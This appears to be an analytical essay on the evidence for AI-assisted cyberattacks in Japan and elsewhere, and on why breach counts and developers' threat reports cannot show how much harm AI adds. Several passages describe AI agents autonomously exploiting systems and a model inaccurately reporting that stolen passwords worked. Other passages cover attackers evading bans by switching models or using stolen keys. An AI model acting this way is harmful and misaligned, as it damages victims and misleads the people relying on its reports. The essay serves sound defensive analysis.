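### Japan's October figures

Japan has the most detailed national data. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), published preliminary counts of personal data breaches through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent trends.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of breaches affecting over 1 million people |
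|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was about nine times the average for April to June and five times the rate in September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day, so the spring rate was already well above the previous year's average. The PPC's figures stop at 16 October and do not show whether the October rate lasted.

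Listed companies and their subsidiaries also disclosed more leaks and losses of personal data in 2026. Tokyo Shoko Research's count for January to October was already a record, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026).

The PPC's summary does not mention AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve it. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office went further on 26 October, judging it highly likely that attackers were using AI to study and break into their targets. According to the office's description, summarised in ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), the intruders searched public web systems exhaustively, broke in where they found an opening, and quickly took personal data from the databases behind them. Breaches of web systems jumped in October, while ransomware attacks remained high.

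That pattern fits an automated agent, but ordinary scanning software can also search thousands of websites. *不正アクセスによる個人情報漏えい等の被害にあわれた方の相談受付強化について* (2026), a notice from the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a Japanese government body, attributes the recent leaks to flaws in web systems and break-ins through suppliers. It does not mention AI in that explanation, though attackers could have used AI in both kinds of attack.

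Better evidence comes from individual intrusions. *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions* (Gooding, 2026) reports that researchers found attackers had used AI in some of them. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) describes how AI helped attackers operate on a larger scale, though they still relied on old systems and weak security. These cases confirm that some attackers in Japan used AI, but not that most of the 830 reports involved it.

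### North American warnings and the security industry

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. In an earlier alert, the FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the framework that the NCSC considers the most prominent. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These statements do not measure how much attacks have increased, because a handful of serious cases can justify a warning.

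Reuters tried to measure the increase by surveying 16 incident response, technology and insurance companies about October, which some in the industry call "Black October". The results appear in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

| Company | What it counted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for incident responders | Five times as many |
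| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll, LevelBlue, Booz Allen Hamilton | Incident responders' cases | Up 72%, 60% and 27% on a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds on October 2025 or a similar period |
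| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025; severe incidents level |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

The largest increases include calls and requests for help, which can rise faster than attacks. On 29 October Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. A victim that Sygnia rejects will probably call other companies, and each may count a new request. The number of cases a company handles can rise more slowly than attacks, because a team with no free staff cannot take on more work.

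Workload is a poor measure of either number. Sophos's billable hours rose by 23 per cent while its incident count stayed flat. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes defenders struggling with newly found flaws and false alarms as well as attacks.

These companies sell protection and benefit from alarm, but three of those surveyed did not support the most alarming account. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek attributed the company's increase to a year-long climb and was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Reuters does not report how many of the incidents showed signs of AI. Insurers also took part, but the article gives no totals for insurance claims. Those totals would be useful because claims record losses rather than suspected attacks.

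### Other explanations for the increase

Newly discovered software flaws could cause a surge in attacks even if the attackers had not changed. In October 2026, researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and European governments took sites offline on 21 October. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Each public fix can help attackers find organisations that have not installed it, and Verizon had already found that organisations were taking longer to patch critical flaws. AI would still have contributed to such a surge, by helping researchers find flaws rather than helping attackers use them.

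The PHP flaws cannot explain Japan's figures, because governments reacted to them five days after the PPC's count ended, but other new flaws might. Data tracking the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use would help, especially if it separated new flaws from ones left unfixed for years. The NCSC's description of familiar weaknesses suggests that older flaws account for much of the British increase.

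One attack on a shared supplier can also produce many reports. The PPC warns that a company and its contractor may both report the same breach, and *Double Trouble* notes that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many customers. *Japan Declares Cybersecurity Emergency* (Pereira, 2026) reports that a single ransomware attack disrupted 495 Japanese organisations, though it is a news article and not strong evidence. Even if all 495 had reported a breach to the PPC in early October, the remaining 335 reports would amount to 21 a day, nearly four times the spring rate. Several such attacks could explain much more of the increase, but only a count of separate attacks would show whether they do.

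Publicity may have led more Japanese companies to report breaches. A minister spoke about the leaks on 6 October, the regulator issued a public alert on 7 October (PPC, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表*, 2026), and the government issued another warning to businesses on 9 October. Companies that read these warnings may have checked their systems and found older intrusions. The law requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so an August intrusion discovered in October could appear in October's figures.

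But publicity is unlikely to account for the whole increase. The alerts were a response to a wave of leaks that had already begun. A minister's warning might prompt a company to notice a small leak, but companies are less likely to overlook one that affects a million people. The PPC received 22 reports of leaks that large in 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months, although some of the 22 may be duplicates.

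New reporting duties are a weaker explanation for October. ScanNetSecurity reported on 6 November that the government, under a separate programme, had asked 258 infrastructure operators to report incidents. This could raise later national totals, but the PPC's count covers only breaches that businesses report to it directly under privacy law. It excludes the financial and telecommunications companies that report through other authorities.

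Better detection could also raise the totals, just as it may have raised the share of riskier accounts in Anthropic's study. AI-run attacks may be detected more often because they are noisy, and noisy attacks are more likely to be counted than quiet ones. The NCSC's staff may also have become better at recognising the frameworks, which would lead them to classify more attacks as AI-assisted.

Explanations specific to Japan cannot account for increases elsewhere. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes a wave of attacks in both countries, and Reuters' survey drew on companies in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. A Japanese supplier or government alert would not have led American companies to seek incident responders. New flaws in widely used software and new tools for attackers could affect all these places at once. Attacks therefore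 probably did increase, and AI probably contributed, but the published figures are not enough to reliably estimate how much of the increase it caused.

### Many new attackers or a few busier ones

Even an exact count of AI-assisted attacks would not show whether AI had created new attackers. Suppose 50 groups each break into four organisations a month, or 200 in total. That total could rise to 1,800 because 400 new groups join in at the same pace, or because the original 50 groups each break into 36 organisations a month. Only the arrival of new groups would suggest that AI had given people an ability they lacked, and even then some of the newcomers might be experienced hackers.

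To tell whether the rise came from beginners or from established groups working faster, investigators would have to link each incident to an attacker, then track how many attackers there were and how many victims each had. A wave of beginners would show up as many previously unknown attackers with one or two victims each, making basic mistakes and often failing against well-defended systems. If established groups were working faster, the number of attackers would stay about the same while the victims per attacker rose. Arrests and seized computers could show what some suspects were able to do before they used AI.

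Investigators are finding those links harder to make. Analysts told CyberScoop that attackers increasingly build new malware for each victim, so one group's attacks may look like the work of several. Unrelated people who download the same publicly available framework also leave similar traces, so their attacks can look like the work of one group. The Japanese web breaches, which shared a uniform method, could therefore be the work of a few busy groups or of many people with the same tool.

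None of the national or industry series described here counts attackers. The closest figure is from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. CyberScoop reported him saying that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, but it didn't give an exact number or an earlier one for comparison. Loui's description suggests that these groups have changed how they work, but some may also be new.

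Rapid7 saw minor intrusions increase sharply while severe ones stayed level. Beginners would produce this pattern if they were breaking into poorly protected systems and getting no further, but so might experienced criminals who had AI agents try thousands of easy targets.

Simple instructions don't establish an attacker's skill level either. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. A beginner could have given those instructions, but so could an expert who saw no reason to write longer ones.

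In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI tools would highly likely enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to carry out intrusions. Its November 2026 warning, as reported, describes faster and cheaper attacks but does not establish that the range of attackers has widened.

Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, described an American company that had agreed to pay a ransomware gang. When it tried to pay, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This one account suggests that established criminals had too much work.

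## Why public reports do not show how much harm AI added

Threat reports, counts of banned accounts and attack statistics don't show how much harm AI added because they don't show what would have happened without it. For example, a ransomware gang that is too busy to collect its ransoms must have carried out many successful attacks, but nobody outside the gang can tell how many succeeded because of AI.

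### A worked example

Murray and colleagues multiply four factors to get the expected yearly harm from one type of attack:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
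| Successful attacks | 100 | 216 | 2.16 |

Suppose 216 attacks succeed, 116 more than would have succeeded without AI, and attackers used AI in 90 per cent of the 216. An investigator who could detect every use would count about 194 incidents that "involve AI". That is about two-thirds more than the number AI added, because many of those attacks would have succeeded anyway.

Now suppose attackers adopt AI just as widely, but it does not help them. There are still 100 successful attacks, and 90 of them involve AI, but AI has added none. The share of attacks involving AI is 90 per cent in both cases, so it does not show how much harm AI added.

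Real figures have the same problem. The Paris Peace Forum's white paper *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) cites a CrowdStrike estimate that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89 per cent in 2025. That count could rise without any increase in the total number of attacks if attackers started using AI in operations they would have carried out anyway.

A count of incidents involving AI can also be too low. Someone might use AI to find a software flaw, then sell an exploit for it to a hundred criminals who don't use AI themselves. Many of their attacks would not have happened without AI, but the victims would find no trace of it.

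The number of successful attacks can rise faster than the harm they cause. If the 100 attacks without AI cost their victims US$50,000 each, the total is $5 million. With AI, attackers may reach more small businesses, which have less to lose. If the average loss falls to $25,000, the 216 attacks cost $5.4 million, 8 per cent more.

### Which factor matters most for beginners

In the table, the rise in attempts has the largest effect. Alone, it would add 50 successful attacks, while the rise in attackers and the better chance of success would each add 20. Together, these separate effects add 90 attacks, and the other 26 additional attacks occur because the factors multiply one another.

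Extra attempts help someone with little skill very little until each one has a realistic chance of success. In another invented example, 5,000 beginners each try to break into two companies a year, with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt. They succeed 10 times in total. If they make three times as many attempts, they succeed 30 times. If AI instead raises their chance of success to 3 per cent, they succeed 300 times. An experienced intruder who already succeeds half the time can at most double that rate, so has more to gain from making more attempts.

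RAND's re-test suggests that AI agents have raised beginners' chances of success. If even part of that improvement carries over to real systems, the added harm will depend heavily on how many beginners are willing to try, which no experiment has measured.

Phishing is different because a beginner can copy an old scam and occasionally fool someone without any help. More attackers and more attempts therefore add harm straight away.

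### What threat reports leave out

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This is the right comparison, but the case studies mostly describe only what happened with AI.

A case becomes public only if the company detects the user, works out what the user was doing and decides the case is worth describing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring against failures of AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria may change over time. A company that bans many accounts may have more criminals among its users or a better team looking for them.

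The users a company misses probably differ from the ones it catches. Some will be careful professionals whose requests look like ordinary programming. Others will be beginners who asked a few questions, got nowhere and left too little evidence to investigate. Missing the professionals makes AI look less useful to attackers than it is, while missing the failed beginners makes it look more useful, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

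Companies also publish notable cases rather than routine ones. This helps defenders who want warning of new methods, but a reader who treats the published cases as a representative sample will overestimate how much a model helps a typical attacker.

Even for the users it catches, a developer sees only part of an attack. The Paris Peace Forum's white paper compares what three kinds of company can observe:

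- AI developers see what a user asks their own model to do, but often not whether it led to a break-in.
- Network security companies see traffic between computers, including signs of an intruder moving around, but not the requests to a model.
- Endpoint security companies, which protect individual devices, see which programs ran and which files the intruder touched, but usually cannot link them to AI.

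Attackers may also use different models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's February 2026 report. If those models belong to different companies, each company might see only requests that look minor, even if the models together did most of the job.

Failed attempts are the hardest to document, and without them nobody can calculate a success rate. Three break-ins are much more impressive out of ten targets than out of ten thousand. Some of Anthropic's cases give the number of both targets and break-ins, such as the hacktivist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets. But these campaigns were notable partly because they succeeded, so their success rates do not represent AI-assisted attackers in general.

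Incident records have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. For 390 of 487 records, the original sources gave no information about how the safeguards performed. Victims often don't report crimes either. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of evidence about AI-enabled attacks, cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 per cent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

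These gaps also weaken arguments that AI has added little harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) observed that phishing attributed to language models did not seem to have increased drastically. That was a reasonable check on the more alarming predictions of the time, but victims rarely know whether a model wrote a well-written phishing message, so the use of models for phishing could grow quickly while few cases were attributed to them.

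### Offenders' accounts of their own success

When a developer does describe the impact of an operation, the evidence often comes from what the offenders typed. Extortionists have as much reason to exaggerate as officials and scam workers, because they have to persuade victims that the stolen data is valuable. In one of Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases, the criminals claimed that they could remotely control electric vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which Anthropic does not present as fact.

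Offenders' records may also describe plans rather than results. In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, daily reports gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end. Adding up a month of these values would not show how much money the scammers received.

The model can also introduce errors. Claude gave the GTG-1002 operators reports of stolen passwords that turned out not to work. An investigator who reads the conversation later may see a confident report of a successful theft and have no way to test it. If the operator believed the report and repeated it to a superior, the investigator would have two statements that appear to support each other but come from the same model error.

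Offenders can also leave details out of their chats. A criminal who uses a chatbot only for translation has no need to mention the money involved, so the transcript may show a trivial request even when the business is very profitable.

Outside evidence can confirm that something happened, as the hashtags did in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Bank records, victims' complaints and seized computers could similarly confirm scam income. But confirming the harm does not show how much of it AI caused.

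### When one company's model adds little and AI adds a lot

Attackers who lose access to one model can often use another, such as a rival company's model or an open-weight model run on their own computers. The Paris Peace Forum also describes a grey market in which intermediaries resell access to commercial models, usually from pools of fraudulently created accounts. It calls this a zone of partial visibility, because the developer can see the requests but may not know who is making them.

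Stolen access creates a similar problem, because the requests at first appear to the developer to come from a legitimate customer, who may be billed for them. Anthropic describes ShinyHunters affiliates who stole the keys that a victim's software used to connect to AI services. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

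The uplift from a single model can be close to zero even when AI as a whole makes a large difference, because attackers who lose access to one model can switch to another. Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of attackers succeed without AI, and 40 per cent succeed with any one of five similar models, each made by a different company. If one company blocks all the attackers, they move to the other four models, and 40 per cent still succeed. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its model adds nothing compared with the others, although the five together raise the success rate by 30 percentage points.

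The two measurements are useful for different decisions. A company considering a new safeguard wants to know whether attackers will switch to another tool, while a government considering rules for the whole industry needs to know what would happen if no model helped attackers. Using a figure for one model as evidence about AI in general causes confusion.

An attacker who switches models may end up with one that is weaker, slower or more expensive, and may have to rebuild tools designed for the original. A model that is much more capable than the others therefore provides uplift that attackers can't get elsewhere, but only until other models match it.

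Substitution also makes misuse harder to observe. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that attackers will probably leave monitored services if open-weight models become comparably cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks do not need the best models. If attackers left, developers would ban fewer accounts while misuse stayed the same or increased, and the fall in bans would look like a fall in misuse.

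### What publishers stand to gain

AI developers choose which cases to publish, and several motives could influence the choice. Catching spies makes a company look vigilant, and showing that its model can run most of an espionage campaign may attract business customers. But a company that finds serious harm may face lawsuits, regulation or angry customers, so it has a reason to emphasise that it stopped the attack or that the attacker gained nothing new.

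Some of these motives encourage overstating the harm from AI and others encourage understating it, so readers cannot correct for them by discounting every claim. The same report can contain both kinds of claim. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which makes AI sound powerful. It also wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and described their safeguards. That finding would be reassuring if it meant the safeguards worked, but attackers using those models might have avoided detection.

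Critics have focused on claims that make AI look powerful, such as those in the GTG-1002 report. In an article on the backlash to that report, The Stack recalled a 2024 post in which Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, an outside researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its fix. Clinton replied that the post was for a broad, non-expert audience. Later models can clearly find such flaws, but the episode shows why outsiders want evidence they can check.

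Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne was more measured in criticizing the GTG-1002 report in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). Murray objected to the missing technical indicators and thought the report's main claim was not very surprising, because many of the tasks in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. But that resemblance makes Anthropic's account more believable, because it means an agent could plausibly have done most of the work.

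Some details in the report, such as Claude's invented findings and the small number of break-ins, also did not help Anthropic's sales. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes one expert who thought such details "ring true". The expert also argued that the case would be concerning even if Anthropic had overstated Claude's autonomy.

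Security companies and consultants have interests too. In the Paris Peace Forum's white paper, Gérôme Billois, a partner at the consultancy Wavestone, describes intrusions by "operators who could not have executed it a year ago". This kind of uplift is the hardest to document, and Billois does not explain how Wavestone knew what those operators could do a year earlier. Wavestone's clients also pay it for help with such threats.

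The best argument for publishing anyway is that only the developer sees what attackers ask its model to do. If developers stopped publishing, policymakers would have to rely on evidence from victims' computers, which seldom shows whether AI was involved, and on private briefings that nobody else can check. Published reports also let other developers look for the same behaviour among their own users, and let outsiders find mistakes, as they did with Opus in 2024. It would be better to make the reports more complete than to publish fewer of them.

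### Estimating the missing numbers

Murray and colleagues tried to supply the missing numbers by asking experts. Their December 2025 study covers nine types of attack, and they rate the typical attacker for each on their scale from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker's level | Type of attack | Modelled effect of 2025 AI on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email fraud | Largest increase |
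| 2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Increase |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| 3 | Overloading online services to disrupt them | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Increase |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Decrease |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Increase |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Increase |
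| 5 | Espionage | Decrease |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure, which starts with a baseline. The researchers used past attack data, case studies and expert advice to estimate what each factor would be if AI gave attackers no real help. Much of the data came from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI.

They then linked the factors to two tests of AI models. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or fix. The researchers described a task from one of the tests and asked experts to suppose that attackers had a model able to solve it. The experts estimated, for instance, how many attackers there would be or how often a particular step would succeed. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence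 that the truth lay within that range.

Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied each set together, which produced a spread of possible totals.

Human experts made the estimates for only one type of attack, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine took part. The nine discussed their estimates online and then revised them. For the other eight types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

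Both the humans and Claude estimated the ransomware model, so their results can be compared directly. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies these factors together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was much larger, in some cases more than ten times Claude's. A few very high estimates also raised the humans' average above the middle half of their own simulated results.

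If Claude was also too cautious about the other types of attack, the table understates the effect of AI. But the humans may have been too pessimistic. Neither set of estimates can be compared with a measured result, because none exists.

The two decreases also need careful interpretation. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools in 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But part of the decrease came from how Claude expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that it often gave ranges too narrow to include rare, very damaging attacks. For example, if nine attacks cause $1 million of damage each and a tenth causes $91 million, the average is $10 million. A forecaster might expect AI to double the typical damage to $2 million and give a range of $1 million to $3 million. That range leaves out the rare disaster and has an average of about $2 million,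 so the model calculates a large fall in harm even though the forecaster expected a rise.

The finding most relevant to beginners, the large estimated increase in amateur phishing, has a different weakness. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive people, so the estimate relies on Claude's opinion of how much a model that can solve hacking challenges would help someone write phishing messages. The phishing experiments are better evidence of that help, although they do not measure money lost.

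The researchers included only types of attack where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so it is not surprising that seven of the nine showed an increase. They also left out combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This was sensible because their method needs a baseline above zero, but it excluded the cases in which AI would give low-skill actors an ability they had never had.

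The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in any of the nine models. Claude's reasons included a greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. But investigators have since described several attackers who used AI agents to work on many victims at once. The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions would make the estimates too high.

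The 2025 estimates are also out of date. They assumed AI that could solve about half of the tasks in Cybench and an eighth of those in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues also modelled AI that could solve every task in both, and estimated significantly more harm. AI has progressed rapidly in the year since, so those higher estimates are probably closer to the present situation.

In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, one critic guessed that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than combining many small estimates. Multiplying many guesses can compound their errors, but estimating each factor separately lets researchers see where experts disagree. Two experts who give totals of $10 million and $100 million may disagree only about the number of attackers, and researchers can then look for data on that number. The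 modellers replied that they planned to add evidence from incidents and larger simulated attacks, which would make the models less dependent on opinion.

### Better ways to measure added harm

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. For example, a developer might record that a banned account was studying a particular hospital's systems on 3 May, and an incident responder might record a break-in at that hospital on 4 May. Matching the two records would show that the attempt had probably succeeded and what harm it did. With enough matches, and records of the attempts that failed, analysts could calculate a success rate for AI-assisted attacks. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Google already compares records of Gemini use with evidence from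 real incidents.

Other organisations would find this harder. They keep records in different formats and under different laws, and the Paris Peace Forum notes that there is no agreed standard for marking an incident as related to AI. A public database could also show attackers how they were detected. Above all, the database would need to cover attacks by similar people with and without AI so that their success rates could be compared, but investigators can rarely be sure that an attacker used no AI.

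The Forum planned to publish an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index from November 2026, combining analysis from developers, security companies and others. Contributors would keep control of their data and share what they had already published or chose to provide. This makes it easier for companies to take part, but an index built from the cases they select will have the same gaps as those cases.

Common reporting standards could close some of those gaps without companies having to share raw data. A useful threat report would include how many accounts the company investigated, how many it described, and how it chose which ones to describe. It would also count failed attempts, separate the offenders' claims from confirmed losses, and include any evidence of what the offenders could do before they used AI. A company could also describe 50 banned accounts chosen at random, which would reveal more about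 ordinary misuse than a dozen remarkable cases. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to go further and require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide.

Bans and model releases offer something closer to an experiment. Suppose a company bans several criminal groups, and their victims fall from 20 a month to 12, a drop of eight. Over the same period, the victims of similar groups that kept their access fall from 20 a month to 18. The banned groups' number would probably have fallen by two anyway, so the ban appears to account for the other six.

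Such a comparison could easily mislead. A company is most likely to notice a group when it is unusually active, so the group's attacks might have fallen even without a ban. The company may also have warned the victims or the police, and any drop the warnings caused would look like an effect of losing the model. And if the banned groups quickly move to a rival service, their attacks may not fall at all, which would show that they did not need this company's model but not that they could do without AI.

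Studying the release of a much stronger open-weight model would avoid the problem of switching, but researchers would have no group without access to use as a comparison. They could instead compare attacks that the model helps with to attacks that it does not. If exploits of web software rose sharply after the release while thefts of unlocked laptops did not, the model would be a plausible cause. Defenders would have the model too, so this comparison would measure its net effect on victims. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offensive skill alone leave out what defenders gain.

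Evidence from victims' computers can help investigators whichever model the attacker used. Malware may contain requests to a language model, and logs may show commands arriving faster than a person could type them. Investigators learn most when they find the attacker's own server, as Gambit Security did in the Mexican case. Otherwise, they have to combine clues. The Stack quotes the security company Volexity as writing that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence" that a group used a language model. Volexity based its conclusion about one China-linked group on the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense.

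Attackers can remove or fake many of these clues, and a company under attack has more urgent work than finding out who or what wrote the malware. Prices on criminal markets may be harder to fake. If AI lets beginners write their own malware, for example, sellers of simple ready-made malware should have to charge less or offer something better.

Researchers could also set up honeypots, decoy systems that record everything an intruder does. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests designing some to attract AI agents and draw out information about them. Honeypots record failed attempts as well as successful ones and do not depend on a victim's willingness to report. They could show whether the number of separate attackers was growing and how far each one got. But a careful attacker may recognise a decoy, and honeypots cannot measure how much harm a successful attack does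 because they contain nothing real to steal.
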